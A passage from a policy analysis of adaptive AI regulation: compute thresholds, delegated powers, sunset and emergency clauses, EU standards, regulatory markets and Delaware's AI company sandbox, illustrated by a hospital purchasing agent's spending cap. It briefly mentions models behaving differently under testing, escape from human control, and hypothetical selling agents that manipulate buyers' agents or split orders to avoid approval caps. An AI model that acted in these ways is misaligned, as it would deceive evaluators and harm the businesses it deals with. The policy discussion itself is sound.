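Developers can work out this number before training starts, and officials can check it against records of how many chips were used and for how long. But a fixed number becomes outdated as developers find ways to do more with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, and SB 53 would no longer cover a new model with that capability. Xavier (2026),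 in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that much recent progress has come from work after the main training run and from giving models more computing time to answer. A rule based only on the scale of training is therefore likely to be incomplete.

As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford to build models that cross an old threshold, even when such models have become ordinary. The threshold can then cover too many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

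A capability test measures what lawmakers care about. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of business users. However, test results arrive only after training, a model may behave differently in the test, and somebody has to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a requirement to pass an assessment before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. An agency without enough staff or tools would therefore have a rule it could not enforce. The sensible approach is to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

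A compute threshold would be useless for the spending cap, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests the agent that broke its budget most often was a small open model, far below either threshold. Drafters should instead measure how often agents place orders that their users did not want.

### Letting officials change the number

A delegated power lets an executive body change defined parts of a law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

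1. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments.
2. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
3. If neither objects, the change takes effect. They can block it but not rewrite it.

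The Commission's power to raise or lower the threshold under Article 51(3) lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can withdraw the power at any time. The Commission can't use it to change what companies above the threshold must do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July, would delegate less. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to choose the numbers that best separate dangerous models from harmless ones, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances usually call for a lower compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set.

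The democratic argument for the restriction is that it stops an official from extending the law to companies that Congress chose to leave out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique from the Canary Institute, would reverse the restriction so that an official could lower the compute threshold. It would probably be better to let the official raise or lower the number within a range that the legislature sets. For the spending cap, the range might be $10,000 to $250,000.

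Congress could not copy the EU's objection procedure as it stands. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Since 1996 Congress has had a quicker way to overturn new regulations, but both chambers have to agree and the president can veto the result. An American drafter who wants legislative control should therefore rely more on the range set in the original statute.

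Delegation also fails when the official has no staff. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill dropped both. In its critique, the Canary Institute points out that the new Under Secretary would have no fixed term and no appropriation. The bill would still require that official to finish three sets of regulations within 180 days.

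### Reviews that end in a recommendation

California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53's definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify that it applies. These criteria favour compute over capability tests. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027.

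Recommendations require few resources and leave the decision to elected legislators, but the legislators can ignore them. The July FRONTIER bill would give the official power to act on its reviews. The official would review the rules for company safety frameworks every year and the thresholds at least every two years, and would have to publish the reasons for the threshold decision. Xavier suggests that public bodies review their own AI controls every three or six months, but has not tested that framework. If reviews were more frequent than tests, some would have no new evidence to consider.

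The United States used a stronger form of review to close military bases, because members of Congress did not want to close bases in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. A spending-cap statute could use the same default. If the reviewers recommended a cap of $20,000, it would take effect after 90 days unless the legislature rejected it.

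### Do sunset clauses make legislatures think again?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters hope the date will force legislators to look at the evidence, but the results have been mixed.

In 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, with powers that would expire after six months unless renewed. Versions of the Act lasted for more than 25 years, until a permanent law replaced them. In the United States, sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent and kept renewing the other two.

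Congress did seriously reconsider one of the renewed provisions. In 2015 it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under that provision, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The expiry date gave opponents leverage, but they also had new information. The remaining temporary provisions lapsed in 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on an extension. The federal ban on assault weapons had also lapsed, in 2004, after ten years.

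Laws can also lapse when few people want them to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, expired for several weeks in autumn 2025. A funding law revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. Sometimes Congress keeps funding programmes after their authorisations expire. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress had provided about $516 billion to such programmes for 2024.

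These are famous cases and not a random sample, so they can't show how often temporary laws get a proper review. They suggest that an expiry date by itself leads to either routine renewal or an accidental lapse. A drafting group that wants the rule reconsidered should require a report on its results about a year before it expires.

An accidental lapse would be especially awkward for a contract rule. Suppose the hospital's agent ordered the 40,000 vials at 11 p.m. on the rule's last day and the supplier accepted an hour later. The statute would have to specify whether the cap still applied. Having the cap revert to a cautious default figure would also be safer than letting it disappear, because without any cap the hospital would again have to argue about the law of mistake. Complete expiry suits temporary experiments better, such as the one proposed in Delaware.

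### Emergency powers

The July FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

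The short time limits are a good safeguard against temporary restrictions becoming permanent by neglect. But the power would not help with bad purchasing. The bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss, from a single incident. It would take 12,500 losses of $80,000 to reach $1 billion, and each would be a separate incident. The bill's list of conduct, which includes cyberattacks, theft and escape from human control, also leaves out honest but oversized orders.

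A contract statute would need its own, much smaller emergency power. An official could lower the cap for 45 days after finding in writing that losses below it had risen sharply. The order should apply only to later purchases, since cancelling contracts that suppliers had already started to perform would cause new losses. An official might use the power under political pressure after one embarrassing story, but perhaps the greater danger is that nobody would collect the figures needed to use it.

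### Laws that adjust automatically

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany argues that legislatures should pass laws now that respond to future developments without another vote. Skladany suggests three mechanisms. A trigger starts a duty when a measure reaches a set level. A sliding scale tightens or loosens a rule gradually. A decision tree contains different rules for different futures, such as extra unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs and better sick leave if it creates them.

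The spending cap could depend on how often orders go wrong. Suppose the legislature will accept an average loss of at most $50 per unapproved order. If a share *p* of those orders goes wrong, and a bad order can't cost more than the cap *C*, the average loss is at most *p* × *C*. The statute could therefore set *C* = $50/*p*. The cap would be $10,000 if one order in 200 goes wrong, $50,000 if one in 1,000 does, and $250,000 if one in 5,000 does.

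*p* is difficult to measure accurately. If the true rate is one bad order in 1,000, testers would expect three in 3,000 test orders, but more than a quarter of the time they would find at most one or at least six. Finding six would cut the cap to $25,000, and finding one would raise it to $150,000, even though the agents had not changed. With 30,000 test orders, the cap would stay between roughly $42,000 and $61,000 about two-thirds of the time. Simulated orders cost little, so testers could run the larger test. The statute could also limit each change to one step.

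Some automatic rules work well. Every five years, American law adjusts the thresholds for simplified federal purchasing to account for inflation, and in October 2025 the limit for the smallest purchases rose from $10,000 to $15,000. Inflation is a good trigger because a statistical office measures it and no single buyer can change it much. Skladany suggests that a law might ban certain training data once models reach "a predetermined AI benchmark". That would be a worse trigger because developers often run benchmark tests and publish the results themselves. A company close to the threshold could choose a weaker test setup or withhold its results.

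Legislatures also override formulas when they dislike the results. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that limited what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. When the formula began to require large cuts, Congress postponed them 17 times, then abolished the formula in 2015. If the formula for agents suddenly cut the cap to $10,000, businesses that had built their ordering around a $50,000 cap would ask the legislature to override it too. Keeping the cap within a range and limiting the size of each change would make such requests less likely.

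### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had for regulating frontier AI in December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ a good deal in how their requirements could change.

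| Proposal | Main control | How it could keep up |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations assess developers, with no binding federal safety standards | In the July text, officials review framework rules yearly and thresholds at least every two years, and can only raise the thresholds |
| MONITOR | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Each approval can take account of what the new model does |
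| SAFE AI | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet government standards | The government sets the standards, and CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |

MONITOR would respond fastest to a new model, because the developer would need the regulator's approval. It might respond less well when a company gives an old model new tools, unless that also required approval.

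The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources that go into developing them. If the limits worked, regulators would have more time to write rules for each new level of ability. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They also identify the bill's main weakness, which is that most measures would start only 18 months after passage, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

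None of the three is designed for purchase contracts. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This might help a supplier that an AI agent had left with thousands of unwanted vials, but a court would first have to decide whether placing a bad order was an action "against" the supplier.

### A capability jump six months after enactment

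Suppose the spending cap takes effect on 1 January 2028. On 1 July a developer releases a selling agent that is far better at persuading buyers' agents to place orders their users do not want. The share of unapproved orders that go wrong rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200, and almost all of these orders are below $50,000. The cap should now be $10,000 under the formula above.

The dates in the table depend on the assumptions beside them, and a slow agency or a fast court would change the order.

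| Device | When the cap could change | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Late July 2028 | An official needs three weeks to make findings |
| Automatic formula | November 2028 | Testing takes place in September, results come out in October, and businesses get 30 days' notice |
| Delegated power, EU procedure | April to July 2029 | The regulator needs six months to prepare the change, and legislators have three to six months to object |
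| Delegated power, July FRONTIER procedure | End of December 2029 | Public consultation takes a year, and a new number waits another 180 days |
| Yearly review | January 2030 | Reviewers report in January 2029 and the legislature acts that year |
| Broad standard instead of a cap | About 2031 | An appeal court rules three years after the first bad orders |
| Sunset clause | January 2032 | The law expires after four years |

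The ruling in 2031 would apply to orders from July 2028, so courts are a little faster than their place in the table suggests. But a hospital setting its limits in 2029 would still have to guess what the court would decide.

Congress's response to a real capability jump fits the lower half of the table. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in American AI policy after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. A discussion draft was out by early June, and the first FRONTIER bill came in July. That was fast for Congress, but none of the three main proposals had become law by early December.

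The quickest devices also miss some evasions. Suppose the new selling agents instead spread one large sale across ten related companies, with each company's share under $50,000. The cap applies to purchases from one seller, so none of these orders would need approval. A test that used only independent sellers would miss the problem, and the formula would leave the cap unchanged. A broad rule against splitting orders to avoid approval would cover this tactic from the first day, even if nobody had imagined it when the statute passed.

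If agents became safer instead, a delay in raising the cap would matter less, because needless approvals do far less harm than bad orders. A statute could therefore lower the cap quickly after one bad set of results and raise it only after two good ones.

### Uncertainty, officials' power and lobbying

A supplier could object that it can't plan around a cap that keeps changing. Skladany answers that automatic rules are more stable, since businesses know in advance how the law will respond. But a supplier that knows the formula still couldn't predict next year's failure rate. Drafters can limit the problem by changing the cap only on two fixed dates a year, publishing it in a form that ordering software can read, and holding each order to the cap in force when the agent placed it.

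Leaving the number out of officials' hands doesn't guarantee certainty either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws for three years. The July FRONTIER bill would have overridden a narrower group of them with no end date, and Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. A company planning around federal law would have had to change its plans twice in six months, even though Congress had enacted nothing.

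A more serious objection is that these devices move power from legislatures to officials. How serious it is depends on what the officials decide. Choosing a cap between $10,000 and $250,000 is a limited technical decision, provided the legislature has already settled who bears the loss, but deciding how fast the whole AI industry may advance is a major political decision, and there is a good case for requiring the legislature to vote on it. Leaving details out of the law may also let companies decide them. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

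Every review also gives lobbyists another chance. A company that sells purchasing agents can send the same two experts each year, while a small hospital will probably send nobody. In October *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft.

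The episode shows that publicity can counter lobbying, but the public saw the draft only because somebody leaked it. A review body should publish every proposed text it receives, with the sender's name, before it recommends anything. Companies lobby over one-off statutes too, and a bad number in a statute with no review may last for decades. The default matters as much as the frequency of review. If a sunset clause ends the cap unless it is renewed, a company that wants no cap only has to delay the vote. If the existing cap stays in force until somebody justifies a new one, the same company has to produce evidence that its agents have improved.

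## Leaving technical detail to standards bodies and licensed private regulators

A company can prove that its agents have improved only if somebody has decided how to test them. If a statute required every company that sells purchasing agents to build in "an effective check on quantity and price", an engineer would still need to know how many bad test orders the check must catch, whether those orders should include items sold in packs of ten, and how hard the testers should try to trick the agent. Legislators are badly placed to answer these questions, and the answers will change as agents change.

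The common solution is to put the aim in the statute and let another body write and revise the detail. In Europe that body is usually a standards organisation. Some American proposals would use private regulators licensed by the government. Under a September 2026 agreement with the White House, six AI companies are hiring outside auditors, but the companies write their own standards for safety controls.

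### Making a European harmonised standard

EU product law has relied on standards bodies since 1985. The legislation contains only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *General FAQ* and its other publications describe roughly these steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), listing the legal requirements that the standard should cover.
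2. A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment, and then normally to a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

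A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the company has broken the Act must prove it. Following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no such presumption.

Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers and do not draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, and it can remove a listed one if the European Parliament or a member state objects. It could also write its own "common specifications" to replace a bad standard, though it has said it has no current plan to.

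### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

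The survey weakens the complaint but doesn't fully answer it. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and outsiders have no way to check. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. A head count is also weak evidence of who does the drafting, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting.

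The Commission answers that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. To provide some balance, it also pays the consumer body ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and a body that represents small businesses leads the group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

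Secrecy is harder to defend because these standards have legal force. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has listed a standard, not to drafts or minutes. On that view, a hospital could read the final test for purchasing agents without learning which vendor asked for a weaker one. A statute that relies on a standard could require the committee to publish its members' employers and clients, as proposed earlier for a drafting group.

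### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission requested the AI Act's standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Adam Leon Smith's newsletter gives two main reasons. The first is that JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standards, has to reach consensus. The second is that the Commission had asked for standards in areas where no established technique existed. Borrowing an international standard didn't help much. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI inside organisations, used a fundamentally different concept of risk from the Act's.

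In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies could skip the formal vote and would hold comments from the enquiry for the next version.

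The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request. UNCITRAL wrote its whole Model Law in less time than that once automated contracting was on its work programme. The other standards were still in development in late October.

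By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. The main obligations for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Parliament voted to delay them on 16 June and the member states' governments agreed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It set two new dates:

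- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early for little benefit, which left them worse off than those that had waited. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, cite both the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay, so faster drafting alone might not have kept the original deadline.

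Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only bought time. The next deadline, in December 2027, will be a fair test of this criticism. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the remaining standards are adopted by the end of 2026 and take as long, companies will have about eight months to apply them before the deadline. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are delayed again, the EU will again have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and postponing the rules.

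### Does any standard cover purchasing agents?

The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. None covers contracts made by AI agents. The hospital's purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, because the Act's list focuses on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. As of October, the Commission had not requested any standard for the general-purpose models that most purchasing agents run on.

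The hospital and its supplier could still write the logging and oversight standards into their framework contract, and a court might look to those standards when deciding what a careful business would have recorded. The Legal Context Protocol, which is outside the EU's programme, helps prove which terms two agents accepted, but it doesn't test whether either agent buys sensibly.

A drafter who wants a standard for purchasing agents should also specify in the statute how much weight a court should give to compliance with that standard in a private dispute. The AI Act's presumption covers only compliance with the Act. If the hospital sues its vendor over the $80,000 loss, the vendor will argue that meeting the standard proves it took care, and the hospital will reply that a standard from 2027 could not have anticipated an agent sold in 2029.

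### Regulatory markets, step by step

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) finds two faults with relying on standards bodies. Relying on them lets private organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, with little say for elected governments. It also assumes that somebody already knows which technical requirements would work, but much of that science has yet to be invented for AI.

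Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" instead. Applied to purchasing agents, their scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one bad order in 1,000.
2. It licenses several private regulators. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company that sells purchasing agents must sign up with one of these regulators. A company that doesn't faces penalties.
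4. The regulator decides what its customers must do and checks that they do it. One regulator might insist on a hard cap in the payment software. A competitor might allow a looser cap but attack the agent every month to see whether it holds.
5. The government audits the results. It can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if the regulator's customers miss the outcome.

A vendor in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. The legislature still makes the political decision about how many bad orders to tolerate, and the regulators compete to find the cheapest way to meet that limit. They could change their tests in weeks. Hadfield expects fees and investment to pay for research that a government agency couldn't afford.

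The closest American example is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA shows that a private regulator can operate under public supervision, but brokers can't choose a competitor, and the Commission doesn't judge FINRA by outcomes. Hadfield acknowledges these differences and notes the criticism that FINRA has come to behave like a government agency. Competition between regulators is therefore the part of the proposal with the least evidence.

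Hadfield also wants a public register of AI agents, which could make a regulator's decisions take effect quickly. Businesses would be legally required to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. If a regulator found that the hospital's agent kept ordering the wrong quantities, the government could suspend its registration, and suppliers' systems would stop accepting its orders the same day. The hospital would then need another way to order drugs, because being unable to order them would be worse than an occasional order with an extra zero.

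### When private regulators compete by being lax

Vendors may prefer whichever regulator demands the least of them. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but sees this as partly a strength because it gives them a reason to avoid pointless burdens. The threat of losing its licence, and with it all its business, limits how far a regulator will go to please vendors. Hadfield also notes that industry can capture public regulators, through campaign money and officials who hope for industry jobs, and thinks private regulators would probably be no worse.

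Whether the threat works depends on how often the government catches a lax regulator. Being lax pays if the extra yearly profit is greater than the value of the licence multiplied by the chance each year that the government discovers the laxity and revokes the licence. If a regulator could gain $1 million a year by being lax and its licence is worth $10 million, it would need to face at least a 10% chance each year of losing the licence to have no incentive to be lax.

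For purchasing agents, the government could probably achieve this. Suppose a careful regulator's customers make one bad order in 1,000 and a lax regulator's customers make two. As with the formula for the spending cap, a sample of 3,000 orders would be too small to tell them apart. If the government suspended any regulator with six or more bad orders, it would catch the lax one only slightly more than half the time and would wrongly suspend the careful one about 8% of the time. With 30,000 orders and a threshold of 45, it would catch the lax regulator about 98% of the time and wrongly suspend the careful one less than 1% of the time. The sample should come from buyers' records, because a lax regulator has no reason to report its own failures.

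This method won't work for rare disasters. One of Hadfield's examples is the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, and no government can wait for attacks to find out whether the regulators are preventing them. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it lacked in the first place.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study the government's payments to private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn to behave well when regulators watch closely, so the regulators catch too little to earn back their effort and become less vigilant. The paper recommends always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The result is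 theoretical and the model leaves out a good deal, but it suggests that a badly chosen reward could defeat the scheme even if every regulator started out honest.

The evidence on auditors is better. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the plants cut their pollution. A regulatory market could use the same rechecks, but assigning regulators at random would end their competition for customers.

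The government may also be afraid to revoke a regulator's licence. Hadfield proposes having several regulators, so that customers can switch, and requiring that customers be able to take their data with them. The number of regulators matters a lot, as a case from auditing suggests. In 2005 American prosecutors deferred a criminal case against the accounting firm KPMG, and many observers thought they feared leaving large companies with only three big auditors.

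### California's independent verification organisations

California came close to adopting a version of this idea. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 text offered civil immunity for harm that certified AI caused. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another version with a weaker benefit, under which a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

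The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported the bill's early approach as a predictable alternative to heavy-handed regulation, but warned lawmakers against setting expectations too soon about who should certify companies. The Gujarat case shows the danger of the immunity, because a developer would have chosen the organisation that could protect it from lawsuits, and the people who might be hurt would have had no say.

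The governor signed a much milder law on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must review the criteria regularly as the technology changes.

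Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A verification organisation may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule bars companies from paying for a favourable result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

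The final law therefore lacks the main parts of a regulatory market. The state sets no outcomes, companies needn't choose a regulator, and a good report doesn't put them in good standing with anyone. The law still gives courts and customers a way to tell a competent auditor from a bad one. This is of some use to the hospital, which could make its vendor's audit a condition of buying the agent. If the agent later ordered ten times too much, a judge could consider the audit without having to treat it as a complete defence.

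Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would extend independent assessment to the federal level, but Congress has not passed it. California's organisations are not yet in place either. Each must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first reports will arrive in 2029.

### The White House Accord

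The White House signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until early December, when the administration published the following, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

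| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company writes its own minimum standards, so two auditors could do honest work and pass companies with enormously different controls. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards are due, and they have no set date to finish. This gives a company time to write standards that it already meets.

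The Accord does not legally oblige the companies to keep these promises. A company that broke one would face bad publicity and an annoyed administration, which may matter if it wants government contracts. American consumer law might also apply if a company misled customers about its audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

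Auditors have asked for more rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without them, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that kept out unaccredited competitors, but the argument is still good because it matches what happened in Gujarat.

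Supporters can fairly point out that the companies, if they keep to their timetable, will have hired auditors about three months after signing, while the EU waited more than three years for one standard. The companies also understand their own models better than any committee, and an auditor with real access may find problems that a standards body wouldn't have known to look for. But none of the published deadlines covers purchasing or contracts, so the hospital shouldn't expect to learn from these audits whether an agent counts vials correctly.

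### Dividing the work for purchasing agents

| | Speed | Technical knowledge | Accountability | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Slow, at 41 months for the first | Broad, but weak where no method exists yet | The Commission can refuse or withdraw a listing | Companies that can afford to attend every meeting |
| Regulatory market | Quick to revise, after a slow start | Potentially the best, if fees pay for research | Strong where the government can measure results | Regulators that compete to please vendors |
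| SB 813 | Criteria due by 2028 | Depends on which auditors apply | The agency can suspend an auditor, and courts weigh each audit | Companies choose and pay their auditors |
| White House Accord | Months | Good inside each company | Mostly publicity | Companies write the standards and hire the auditors |

A legislature can divide the work among several bodies, but it should decide for itself who bears the loss from a bad order and how many bad orders are tolerable. A standards body is a reasonable choice for things that change slowly and that everyone must do in the same way, such as the format of an agent's log. Tests for new tricks go out of date faster, so licensed testers could handle them. The government could check their results against hospitals' own records, at first in one sector where bad orders are common enough to count.

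The statute also has to work before any of these bodies has finished drafting, or their delays will hold up the law, as they did with the AI Act. It could start with a simple default, such as human approval for every order above $10,000, which a vendor could escape only by passing the official test once it was ready. Vendors would have a strong commercial reason to help finish the test, though the legislature would have to watch that they didn't make it too easy.

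## Trying the rules in a limited market before making them permanent

A legislature that is unsure how a rule will work can try it on a few companies first. It usually does this through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials relax some rules for a limited time. Delaware is considering one for a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage in place of a person. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity. The agent would own nothing. The company would sign contracts, hold property and answer lawsuits, and a human-owned business would own the company.

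Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware, so a form of company that succeeds there has a good chance of spreading. Several other states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's draft law is unusual in specifically allowing an AI agent to be the manager. The public text dates from 2 June 2026. Nobody had introduced it in the state's General Assembly by 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027.

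### How Delaware wrote the draft

In July 2025 a state resolution asked Delaware's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents. A committee under Patrick Callahan studied the idea for about a year and proposed the bill in June 2026. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was its principal drafter. The state's partner was Norm Ai, a company that sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, and the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan in *Fortune*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) calls the work a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai".

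The group had corporate lawyers, officials and a vendor. The published accounts mention nobody who represented the hospitals, suppliers and other businesses that would have to collect debts from an AIC. The emphasis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) fits that membership. Its 36 pages include thorough rules on forming a company, serving court papers on it and winding it up. But the act requires no test of the AI agent before the company starts trading, and it lets the Secretary of State choose the minimum capital.

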